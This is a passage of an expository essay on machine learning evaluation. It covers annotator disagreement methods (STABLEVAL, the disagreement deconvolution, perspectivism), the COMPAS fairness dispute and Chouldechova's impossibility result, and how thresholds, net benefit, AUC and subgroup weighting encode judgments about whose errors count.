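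The best detector changed only in the crack task. Lampert and colleagues think it stayed the same in the other tasks partly because the winners were well ahead. The landslide ranking never changed. The five annotators for that task, all familiar with mapping landslides, had drawn similar outlines.

In the experiment, detectors also usually scored higher against a majority reference than against the individual annotators. Most people mark the obvious features, which software also finds easily, so a majority reference leaves out many of the harder cases. A stricter agreement threshold increased this bias. With only four detectors per task and two annotators for the blood vessels, the study can't establish how often rankings change in general, but it does show that a majority label is not a neutral average of opinions.

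Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, make the stability of rankings an explicit goal. They rank systems using all the annotators $R$, then again using a random subset $R'$, and define stability as

$$\mathbb{E}_{R'}\big[\tau_b(\text{rank}(S_R),\, \text{rank}(S_{R'}))\big],$$

where $S_R$ stands for the systems' scores from annotators $R$ and $\tau_b$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Majority vote can be unstable because removing one person can reverse a label that was decided by a single vote. If two systems have close scores, a few such reversals can swap them.

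STABLEVAL estimates confusion matrices much as Dawid and Skene's method does, but it doesn't reduce the result to one label. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct (worth 1 point) and a 40% chance of being partly correct (worth half a point), it earns 0.8 points.

One test of STABLEVAL used human judgments of how six older language models, including GPT-4, responded to a set of questions called MT-Bench. Annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses. A model's rank varied least across subsets of annotators under STABLEVAL, with an average standard deviation of 0.197, compared with 0.223 under Dawid-Skene and 0.259 under majority vote. With all the annotators included, the three methods gave the same ranking. The scores differed much more between methods. Vicuna-13B, for example, scored 0.478 under majority vote and 0.622 under STABLEVAL.

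STABLEVAL helped less on other datasets. All three methods gave perfectly stable rankings for abusive conversations and for the factual accuracy of summaries, but each of those datasets had only two systems to rank. On a small set of medical summaries with two annotators, STABLEVAL had a worse rank spread (0.587) than the other methods (0.503). In simulations, Dawid-Skene came closer than STABLEVAL to the systems' true scores.

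Stability is useful, but it has little to do with whose views a ranking reflects. STABLEVAL still assumes that each response has one true level of correctness, and Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could obscure real minority perspectives. In the 70–30 example, majority vote with a hundred annotators per comment would also be very stable, because the minority would almost never change the result.

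### The disagreement deconvolution

Another approach drops the single label and scores the model against each annotator's labels. But those labels include slips as well as opinions. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed removing the slips before scoring by estimating each person's "primary label", the one they would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly.

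The first step is to estimate how often annotators depart from their primary label, using items that the same person labeled twice. Call this probability the flip rate, $f$. In a yes-or-no task, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is $r = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}.$$

Few datasets contain enough repeats to estimate a flip rate for each person and item, so Gordon and colleagues group items by how evenly annotators split on them and estimate one rate per group. In a large collection of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time in the group that includes comments with a 6-to-4 split. That group's flip rate is 0.176.

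The second step corrects the label shares. If a share $p^*$ of people would call a comment toxic as their primary label, the share who do so on a given occasion is $p = (1-f)p^* + f(1-p^*)$, and therefore

$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}.$$

For a comment that six people call toxic and four don't, this gives

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.176}{0.648} = 0.65 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.4 - 0.176}{0.648} = 0.35.$$

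Gordon and colleagues report 0.54 and 0.28 for this example because they set aside the remaining 18% as non-primary labels. They leave those labels out of the test set, so the proportions end up almost the same. Slips pull every split toward 50–50, so the correction makes the split less even. The method sets any share smaller than the flip rate to zero, so at a flip rate of 0.176 it would remove one dissenter out of ten.

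In the last step, the method draws new labels for each item, ideally ten or more, from the corrected shares and computes any ordinary metric against them. A model that flags the 6-to-4 comment is right for about 65% of the draws.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to five datasets. For each, they calculated the score of a perfect majority predictor, a hypothetical model that always gives the majority's answer. By the usual method, it would score 100% on all five.

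| Task | Metric | Scored against raw labels | Scored after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Which sense of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in small photos | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

They also tested a real toxicity model built with a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 after the correction. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision hardly changed (0.527 to 0.514).

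A hypothetical example shows why recall can fall so far. Suppose 65% of people find each of 100 comments toxic, and 5% find each of another 900 toxic. A classifier that always predicts the majority view flags only the first 100. If one randomly chosen person judges each comment, we can expect 65 "toxic" verdicts among the flagged comments and 45 among the rest. Precision is then 65% and recall is 65/110, or 59%, even though accuracy is 92%. Recall is low because the small minorities who find each unflagged comment toxic together account for 45 of the 110 toxic verdicts.

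The real model scores 0.726, close to the perfect majority predictor's 0.734. This suggests that disagreement between people accounts for most of the shortfall, and that a better model of the same kind would score only slightly higher. Gordon and colleagues describe the predictor's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach, which is true of accuracy but not of the other metrics. A model that flagged every comment would have a recall of 100%. A model that reported what share of people find each comment toxic could rank the comments better than one that only says yes or no, and so get a higher AUC.

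### How far to trust the correction

Gordon and colleagues could check their correction because some annotators in the Jigsaw data had labeled the same comment three or more times. For 577 comments, they built an ideal test set using each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. They then picked one of each person's answers at random, to simulate an ordinary dataset, and applied the correction. It moved the accuracy score 27.4% closer to the ideal score and the ROC AUC 35.5% closer, leaving most of both gaps.

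The result also depends on how the researcher estimates flip rates. For datasets with no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues use a technique from recommender systems, which predicts each person's answers from those of people who tend to answer similarly. They treat the prediction errors as flips. In the toxicity data, the perfect majority predictor's AUC was 0.806 with this technique, compared with 0.734 when they used repeated labels. The credibility and word-sense results in the table rely entirely on the technique, and the credibility dataset has only 50 articles. The technique is also likely to make a person with unusual but consistent opinions look like someone who makes many slips.

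Some annotators might accept either answer on a borderline comment, but the method counts the model as wrong whenever its answer doesn't match their primary label. The annotators also may not resemble the people the model's decisions will affect, which is a problem with majority labels too.

Giving each annotator one vote also has a consequence that Gordon and colleagues call the tyranny of the majority. The easiest way for a developer to raise the corrected score is to please the largest group. The lower score does make the dissatisfied people visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight they should get. (A later method called jury learning leaves that choice to whoever deploys the model.)

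### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and evaluations should keep annotators' differing labels. Cabitza and colleagues trace it partly to Aroyo and Welty (2015), who listed seven "myths" about human annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad.

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivism means collecting many opinions, or holding a discussion in which everyone can speak, and then settling on a single label. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels through training and testing. They recommend at least 12 annotators for yes-or-no tasks, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. With 12 annotators, a split of 10 to 2 is significant at the 5% level. That split is good evidence that most of the pool shares the majority's view, but it isn't evidence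 that the other two annotators are mistaken.

They argue that the approach suits medicine as well as subjective language tasks. In one study they cite, specialists identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, and structured group discussion didn't fully resolve the disagreement.

Strong perspectivism rules out ordinary accuracy, which needs one label per item. Researchers have mainly used two replacements.

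**Per-annotator error** compares the model's prediction for each person with what that person said, then averages over people. It requires a model that predicts individuals, and annotators' slips limit the best possible score. If annotators depart from their settled opinions 10% of the time, a model that perfectly predicts those opinions will still be only 90% accurate.

**Distance between distributions** compares the share of annotators who chose each label, $p$, with the shares the model predicts, $q$. The most common version is cross-entropy,

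$$H(p, q) = -\sum_y p(y) \ln q(y),$$

where lower is better. It has an awkward property. If everyone finds a comment toxic and the model predicts 60%, the cross-entropy is 0.51. If people split evenly and the model correctly predicts 50%, it is 0.69. The perfect prediction gets the worse score because cross-entropy includes the disagreement among the annotators themselves.

Subtracting that part gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for every perfect prediction. It still penalizes errors of the same size differently. The penalty is 0.31 for predicting 90% when the truth is 60%, but 0.23 for the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average. Xu and Jurgens cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who show that such faults, which are worst in cross-entropy, can hide real differences between models.

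A distribution also omits who holds which view. Suppose half the annotators flag only the first of two comments and the other half flag only the second. A model that attributes each group's labels to the other group has a per-annotator accuracy of zero, but it still predicts the correct 50–50 split on both comments, so its distributional score is perfect.

The observed share of annotators who flag a comment is unreliable when there are few annotators. If 30% of the pool would flag a comment, there is a 17% chance that none of five randomly chosen annotators will, and the pool will look unanimous. With 12 annotators, the chance is about 1%.

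Gordon and colleagues raise a more practical objection to distributional metrics. A platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split gets a perfect score, but 40% of people will still disagree with the platform's decision if it sides with the majority, and 60% will if it sides with the minority.

### Which annotators the models predict badly

Perspectivist models are supposed to represent people whom majority labels leave out. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested whether they do. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets to predict individual annotators' unseen ratings. They measured each annotator's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently.

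Prediction error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement among annotators (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). Error here is squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range, so for yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no labels, the increase would mean 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. No single family of algorithms accounted for the result.

The amount of data an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. If people with unusual views were hard to predict only because the algorithms had seen too few of their labels, more labels should help. But Lowmanstone and colleagues' study is correlational, and they didn't test what happens when the same person supplies more labels.

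Random answering may explain part of the effect, since people who answer at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their answers. The study's disagreement score doesn't separate them from people with consistent minority opinions. Telling them apart would require asking annotators to label the same items more than once. Until someone does that, a model could have a good average per-annotator score while serving dissenters badly, so the scores of frequent dissenters are worth reporting separately.

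### Does keeping disagreement keep the errors?

The main objection to perspectivism is that treating every label as valid means accepting careless mistakes too. Xu and Jurgens concede that the disagreement in existing datasets may come from confusion and fatigue as well as real differences in perspective. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

The deconvolution results show roughly how serious the problem is for different tasks. On word senses, the perfect majority predictor falls 1.3 points short of a perfect score against raw labels and 0.3 points short after the correction, so about three-quarters of the apparent disagreement was slips, and the objection is largely right on this task. The correction removes about a quarter of the shortfall on credibility, 12% on toxicity and 2% on adult content.

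These figures probably understate the errors, because the correction captured only about a third of the effect of slips in the validation test. If the same is true of the full toxicity dataset, slips would account for roughly a third of the shortfall there, and most of it would still come from people who consistently disagree with each other. However, the correction can't detect a mistake that someone makes consistently.

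Removing contested items also makes a score misleading. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of about 24,000 tweets in which a majority of annotators labeled 5% as hate speech, but annotators were unanimous on only 1.3%. A researcher who kept only unanimous labels would discard about three-quarters of the tweets that the majority labeled hate speech and test the model on the most obvious examples. The score would go up, but the model would still have to classify contested tweets once a platform used it.

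When evidence such as a biopsy can settle a question, a model shouldn't get credit for matching radiologists who were wrong, though their labels are still useful as a record of how hard the scan was to read. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset builders release the individual labels and let each user decide whether and how to combine them. A user who has those labels can take a majority vote, fit a Dawid-Skene model or look for careless annotators, none of which is possible with only the final labels.

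## Whose mistakes does a metric count, and at what weight?

Even if everyone accepts the reference labels, and therefore the four counts in the confusion matrix, an evaluator still has to choose which counts to compare and how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. People whom a model affects in different ways have reasons to choose differently.

### One table, several questions

In the earlier screening example, a model checked 1,000 scans, found 60 of the 100 tumors and raised 30 false alarms. A hospital manager who has to book follow-up tests will want to know what share of the 90 flagged patients have a tumor (the precision, 67%). A healthy person considering a scan will want to know how often the model flags healthy people (the false positive rate, 3.3%). A health minister may ask whether the screening program reduces deaths, which the table doesn't show.

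In the conference tutorial *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, Narayanan (2018) set out to make explicit the values embedded in mathematical definitions of fairness. According to *TL;DS*, notes on the tutorial, he looked at the confusion matrix for a court's risk score from three perspectives. The decision-maker asks how many of the people labeled high-risk will reoffend, the defendant asks about the false positive rate, and society may ask whether the selected group is demographically balanced.

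Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Error rates group people by what happened to them, which they consider closer to the viewpoint of the people judged. Precision groups people by the decision, which is all the decision-maker knows at the time. The paper cites an argument that precision is the better basis for judging fairness for this reason.

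That argument seems stronger for patients than for defendants. A patient doesn't know whether she has a tumor, so once the model flags her, she needs to know the precision too. A defendant who doesn't intend to commit a crime already counts himself among the people who won't reoffend, and the false positive rate is the share of those people whom the score gets wrong. The three positions also leave out anyone harmed by a false negative, such as a patient whose tumor the model misses or the victim of a crime by someone labeled low-risk. For them the most relevant figure is the false negative rate, which is 40% in the screening example.

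### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, despite the problems with that proxy described earlier. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. Some percentages are calculated here from ProPublica's counts.

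| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labeled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received the higher-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's developer, "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued for predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label should be right equally often in each group. The tool did reasonably well by that test, and the label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants.

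Both sides calculated correctly from the same false positives, the 805 Black and 349 White defendants whom COMPAS labeled higher risk but police didn't arrest again. They account for 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the White defendants whom police didn't arrest again, but 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the White defendants whom COMPAS labeled higher risk. Changing the denominator therefore changes which group looks worse off.

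The percentages may not be exact. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reports an important data error in the files ProPublica built for the two-year analysis. But the conflict between the two tests doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Why the two tests conflict

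Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool which makes mistakes can't have equal precision and equal error rates in two groups that reoffend at different rates. Take a group in which a share $p$ of people reoffend, called the base rate. The tool flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, so true positives make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. If the precision is PPV, then each true positive comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives on average. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by $1-p$ gives them as a share of the people who don't reoffend:

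$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose that precision and recall are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, at 60% precision | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
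| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Although the tool has the same precision and recall in both groups, a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in one group as in the other. With precision and recall equal, this gap disappears only if the groups have the same base rate of reoffending or the tool raises no false alarms. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes more broadly that, except in trivial cases, no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

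The identity doesn't make the whole COMPAS gap unavoidable, though. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. This ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher recall for Black defendants and 0.85 from their slightly higher precision. A court could have narrowed the gap by accepting a difference in another measure. Chouldechova calculated that matching the White false positive rate while keeping precision equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ and equalize both error rates, for example with a separate cutoff for each group. But then two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

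To see what unequal error rates can do to people, Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing rule under which everyone labeled high-risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_b-\text{FPR}_w).$$

If a high COMPAS score adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who are not rearrested would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who are not rearrested. Among defendants who are rearrested, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more, because COMPAS wrongly labels fewer of them low risk. If a high score instead brings help, such as a place in a support program, these differences would favor Black defendants.

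Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among defendants whom police didn't rearrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

Unequal error rates don't prove that a decision rule is unfair. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026), a set of notes for a Harvard lecture, describes a lender who knows everyone's exact probability of repaying and lends to anyone with a probability of at least 75%. In one group, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in another from 50% to 100%. The lender turns away 56% of the people in the first group who would have repaid, but only 42% in the second. Every score is correct and everyone faces the same cutoff, so the error rates differ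 only because the two groups' probabilities are distributed differently. A gap in error rates shows who bears the mistakes, but explaining the gap takes other evidence.

De Raaij notes that researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria in the past decade without agreeing on one, and thinks the lack of agreement slows the use of fairness-aware systems. Narayanan welcomes the variety because, in his view, technical considerations can't settle moral debates. Chouldechova's identity partly supports him, since collecting more data on defendants would not show which of the conflicting criteria a court should satisfy.

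### Costs hidden in a threshold

A court or hospital that wants a yes or a no from a score also has to choose a threshold. If a case has probability $q$ of being positive, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of $q\,C_{FN}$, where $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$. Flagging is the cheaper option once $q$ exceeds

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

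The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who picks a threshold has implicitly weighted one error against the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Choosing a threshold of 0.5 means treating the two errors as equally harmful.

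Accuracy involves the same assumption. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write the average cost of a model's errors as

$$R = c\cdot\frac{FP}{n} + (1-c)\cdot\frac{FN}{n},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a false positive as a share of the two costs combined. When $c$ is one half, accuracy equals $1-2R$. In the screening example, $R$ is 0.035 and accuracy is 93%. Flores and colleagues point to prostate cancer screening as a case where equal costs make little sense. A missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients differ in how they weigh the two.

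For risk scores in criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. At the lowest estimate, a court should flag anyone whose risk exceeds 28%. Among defendants labeled low-risk in ProPublica's data, police later arrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants, so by that standard a court should treat even the average low-risk defendant as high-risk. The estimates may, however, assume more serious crimes than the arrests counted here. If a false positive is instead ten times as bad as a false negative, as in the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, the threshold rises to 91%. A defendant and a police chief could therefore accept every label in the data and still disagree this much about the threshold.

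Medical researchers often build the cost ratio into a measure called net benefit:

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the exchange rate that the threshold implies. The table shows it for the screening example, with the model's 90 flags held fixed.

| Threshold $t$ | False alarms that equal one missed tumor | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
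|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | +0.059 | +0.082 |
| 0.1 | 9 | +0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.03 | −0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −3.50 |

Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Accuracy is 93% in every row, but the best policy depends on how bad a missed tumor is compared with a false alarm. The model is worth using only if a missed tumor is between half and about 22 times as bad. If the ratio is higher, the hospital would do better to flag everyone. If it is lower, perhaps because the tumors grow slowly and the follow-up surgery is dangerous, the hospital would do better to flag nobody.

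Keeping the flags fixed makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but a doctor who worried more about missed tumors would also lower the model's threshold and flag more people. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) worked through a real case of this kind in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The model, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A common recommendation is to operate extensively when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumor treated that way.

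At that threshold, in data on 894 women, ADNEX missed 20 of 434 malignant tumors and correctly cleared 296 of 460 benign ones. Giving every woman the extensive operation would miss no cancers, but it would spare no one unnecessary surgery. At nine unnecessary operations to one missed cancer, sparing 296 women counts as much as catching about 33 cancers, which is 13 more than ADNEX missed. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per malignant tumor. Van Calster and colleagues recalculated which tumors ADNEX would flag at each threshold and found that, throughout this range, using it was better than operating extensively on everyone or on no one.

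The same data show how accuracy can mislead. ADNEX's probabilities were somewhat off for these patients, so the team recalibrated them. Measures that reward correct probabilities improved, but accuracy, F1 and several similar measures became much worse. A surgeon who uses a 10% threshold deliberately flags many women whose risk is between 10% and 50%. Most of them have benign tumors, and accuracy counts each of these false alarms as a full error.

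### What ROC AUC leaves out

ROC AUC covers all thresholds, so nobody has to pick one, but it can give the same score to models that suit quite different people. Suppose two models screen the same 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumor, and both have an AUC of 0.8. Model A ranks 80 of the tumor scans above every clean scan and the other 20 below every clean scan. Model B ranks all 100 tumor scans above 720 of the clean scans but below the other 180.

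A hospital could use Model A to find 80 tumors without a single false alarm, but it would have to flag everyone to find the rest. With Model B, it could find all 100 tumors with 180 false alarms. Model B is better only if a missed tumor is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the AUC contains no information about how bad each error is.

AUC also ignores calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that ADNEX would have the same AUC if all its probabilities were divided by 100, but surgeons following it would then advise even women at very high risk against the extensive operation. In COMPAS, a closely related ranking measure was almost the same for White defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%), despite the gap in their false positive rates.

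A more technical objection comes from the statistician David Hand. For a calibrated model with scores $s(x)$ and a base rate of $\pi$, Flores and colleagues give his result as

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\,E\big[R^*(s(x))\big],$$

where $R^*(c)$ is the average cost of errors when the threshold is $c$. The expectation runs over the model's own scores. AUC is therefore an average over cost ratios after all, but the distribution of the model's scores determines how much each ratio counts. Two models with differently distributed scores get different weights, and neither set of weights has anything to do with what patients or defendants care about.

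Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC against critics who call it misleading when positives are rare. They argue that it clearly measures how well a model separates people with a condition from people without it, and was never meant to reflect how serious each kind of error is. They recommend reporting it alongside a calibration plot and net benefit, and add that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful by itself. Flores and colleagues also consider AUC appropriate when an institution can help only a limited number of people and that number varies. For example, a hospital with a few free intensive care beds needs to rank patients correctly more than it needs accurate probabilities.

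The choice of metric can determine which model ranks first. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer risk, which doctors consider when deciding whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for offering the drug range from 1.66% to 3%. One of the models was a version of XGBoost, a popular machine learning method, that the team had adjusted for a 2% threshold. Log loss adds up weighted errors over all thresholds, with extra weight on extreme ones. The last column restricts log loss to the range that doctors use.

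| Model | AUC (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) | Log loss, 1.66–3% only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | **0.606** | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | **0.155** | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost adjusted for 2% | 0.591 | 0.193 | **0.0123** |

A different model comes first in each column. The winning margins in AUC and overall log loss are tiny, but in the range that matters for the drug, the adjusted model's costs are about 20% lower than the others'. It also has the worst overall log loss of the four, so a team using that standard measure would have rejected it.

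### Whose errors fill the average

Accuracy gives every test item the same weight, so a group's influence on the score depends on how many items it supplies:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g,$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the test set and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy for that group. Suppose a face classifier is right for 99% of 900 photos of lighter-skinned people and 70% of 100 photos of darker-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%. Halving the errors on the darker-skinned faces would add only 1.5 points. If the two groups had equal weight, the same classifier would score 84.5%.

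*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial systems that classified faces by gender, is the best-known demonstration of this problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Breaking down the results by skin type alone or gender alone would have made this harder to see, because it would have averaged those women with people whom the systems classified more accurately.

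A reasonable argument for weighting each item equally is that, if the test set mirrors the people who will encounter the model, each person counts once, whatever their group. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that this assumes the same error harms everyone equally. Refusing someone a loan for their education probably affects their life more than refusing a similar loan for a vacation home. Equal weighting also assumes that each decision affects only one person, whereas refusing a loan to one member of a family may make it harder for another to repay theirs.

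Items within a group can also differ in importance. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares failing to recognize a pedestrian on the sidewalk with failing to recognize one crossing the road. Each counts as one missed pedestrian, so an evaluator has to go back to the images to tell them apart, and most evaluations use only the outputs and the labels.

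Users don't weigh all errors equally either. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment with 225 people, some of whom saw the output of one of three invented classifiers. All three sorted shoppers' requests for laptops and jackets with 73% accuracy, but they differed in whether their mistakes fell on items that people find easy, difficult or impossible to classify. Participants judged the classifier least accurate when it got the easy items wrong. Little was at stake in this task, and perceived accuracy isn't the same as harm. A doctor might worry more about errors on difficult scans, since nobody else is likely to catch them.

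### What researchers report

Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers published from 2017 to 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, 74 an F-score or similar overlap measure, 48 precision and 44 an AUC-type measure. Many papers used more than one. Only 31 tested whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Few papers broke down results by subgroup, and none included a fairness analysis.

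The team identified six assumptions that someone would have to make to treat accuracy as a measure of whether a model is fit for use:

- Only consequences matter, so it is irrelevant how the developers got their data or treated their workers.
- The inputs and reference labels capture everything relevant about the setting.
- Once the model has produced an output, the input no longer matters.
- Benefits and harms to different people all fit on one numerical scale.
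- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the cases the model will meet in use.

Few researchers would endorse the whole list of assumptions, but Hutchinson and colleagues argue that even sophisticated evaluations keep some of them. A fairness audit that compares recall between groups, for example, re-examines the inputs and separates the types of error, but it usually keeps the other assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite Birhane and colleagues (2022), who studied the values expressed in machine learning papers and found that the field emphasizes accuracy, generalization and novelty and pays little attention to values such as safety.

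A larger and more recent count suggests that habits have changed little. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers at each that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. At CHIL, which covers health, ROC AUC was more common. Measures such as log loss, which reward correct probabilities over a range of thresholds, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

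The two counts aren't directly comparable because they cover different conferences and kinds of model. The FAccT figure is still striking, since its authors are presumably more aware than most that errors affect people differently. But reporting accuracy doesn't mean they ignored those differences, because a paper can also report error rates for each group.

### The case for simple metrics

Calculating accuracy requires only outputs and labels, so two teams that disagree about how much each type of error matters will still get the same number. Datasets don't include weights for different errors, and for many tasks nobody has tried to estimate them. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations of a learning method from evaluations of an application. A researcher comparing a new training method with an old one may have no patients or defendants in mind, and so no basis for weighting the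 errors.

Fixed metrics also make it harder for developers to choose weights that favor their own model. In the AUC example, Model A is better if a missed tumor is five times as bad as a false alarm, and Model B is better if it is fifteen times as bad, so each developer could announce the ratio that suits them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing study protocols in advance to prevent such "performance hacking". Without a published protocol, a standard metric gives only partial protection, because there are many standard metrics and they can favor different models, as the breast cancer comparison shows. Announcing the measure beforehand works equally well for accuracy and for a cost ratio.

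In some tasks, both kinds of error are about equally harmful. A machine that sorts mail does roughly as much harm by reading a 3 as an 8 as by reading an 8 as a 3, so accuracy is the right measure. But it is easy to assume equal harm where it doesn't exist. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* describes a model for detecting the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA in wound samples. A threshold of 0.5 was chosen in advance as a "neutral" reference point, and the paper states that it weights both errors equally and isn't a recommendation for treatment. This threshold makes the results easy to compare with others, but it isn't neutral between a patient whose resistant infection goes untreated and one who takes a stronger antibiotic than necessary.

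Even in low-stakes software, developers may misjudge which errors users consider worse. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a study by Kocielnik and colleagues of a tool that finds meeting requests in emails. Users rated the tool as less accurate when its designers had tuned it to avoid false positives, although other researchers had argued that false positives generally annoy users more than false negatives.

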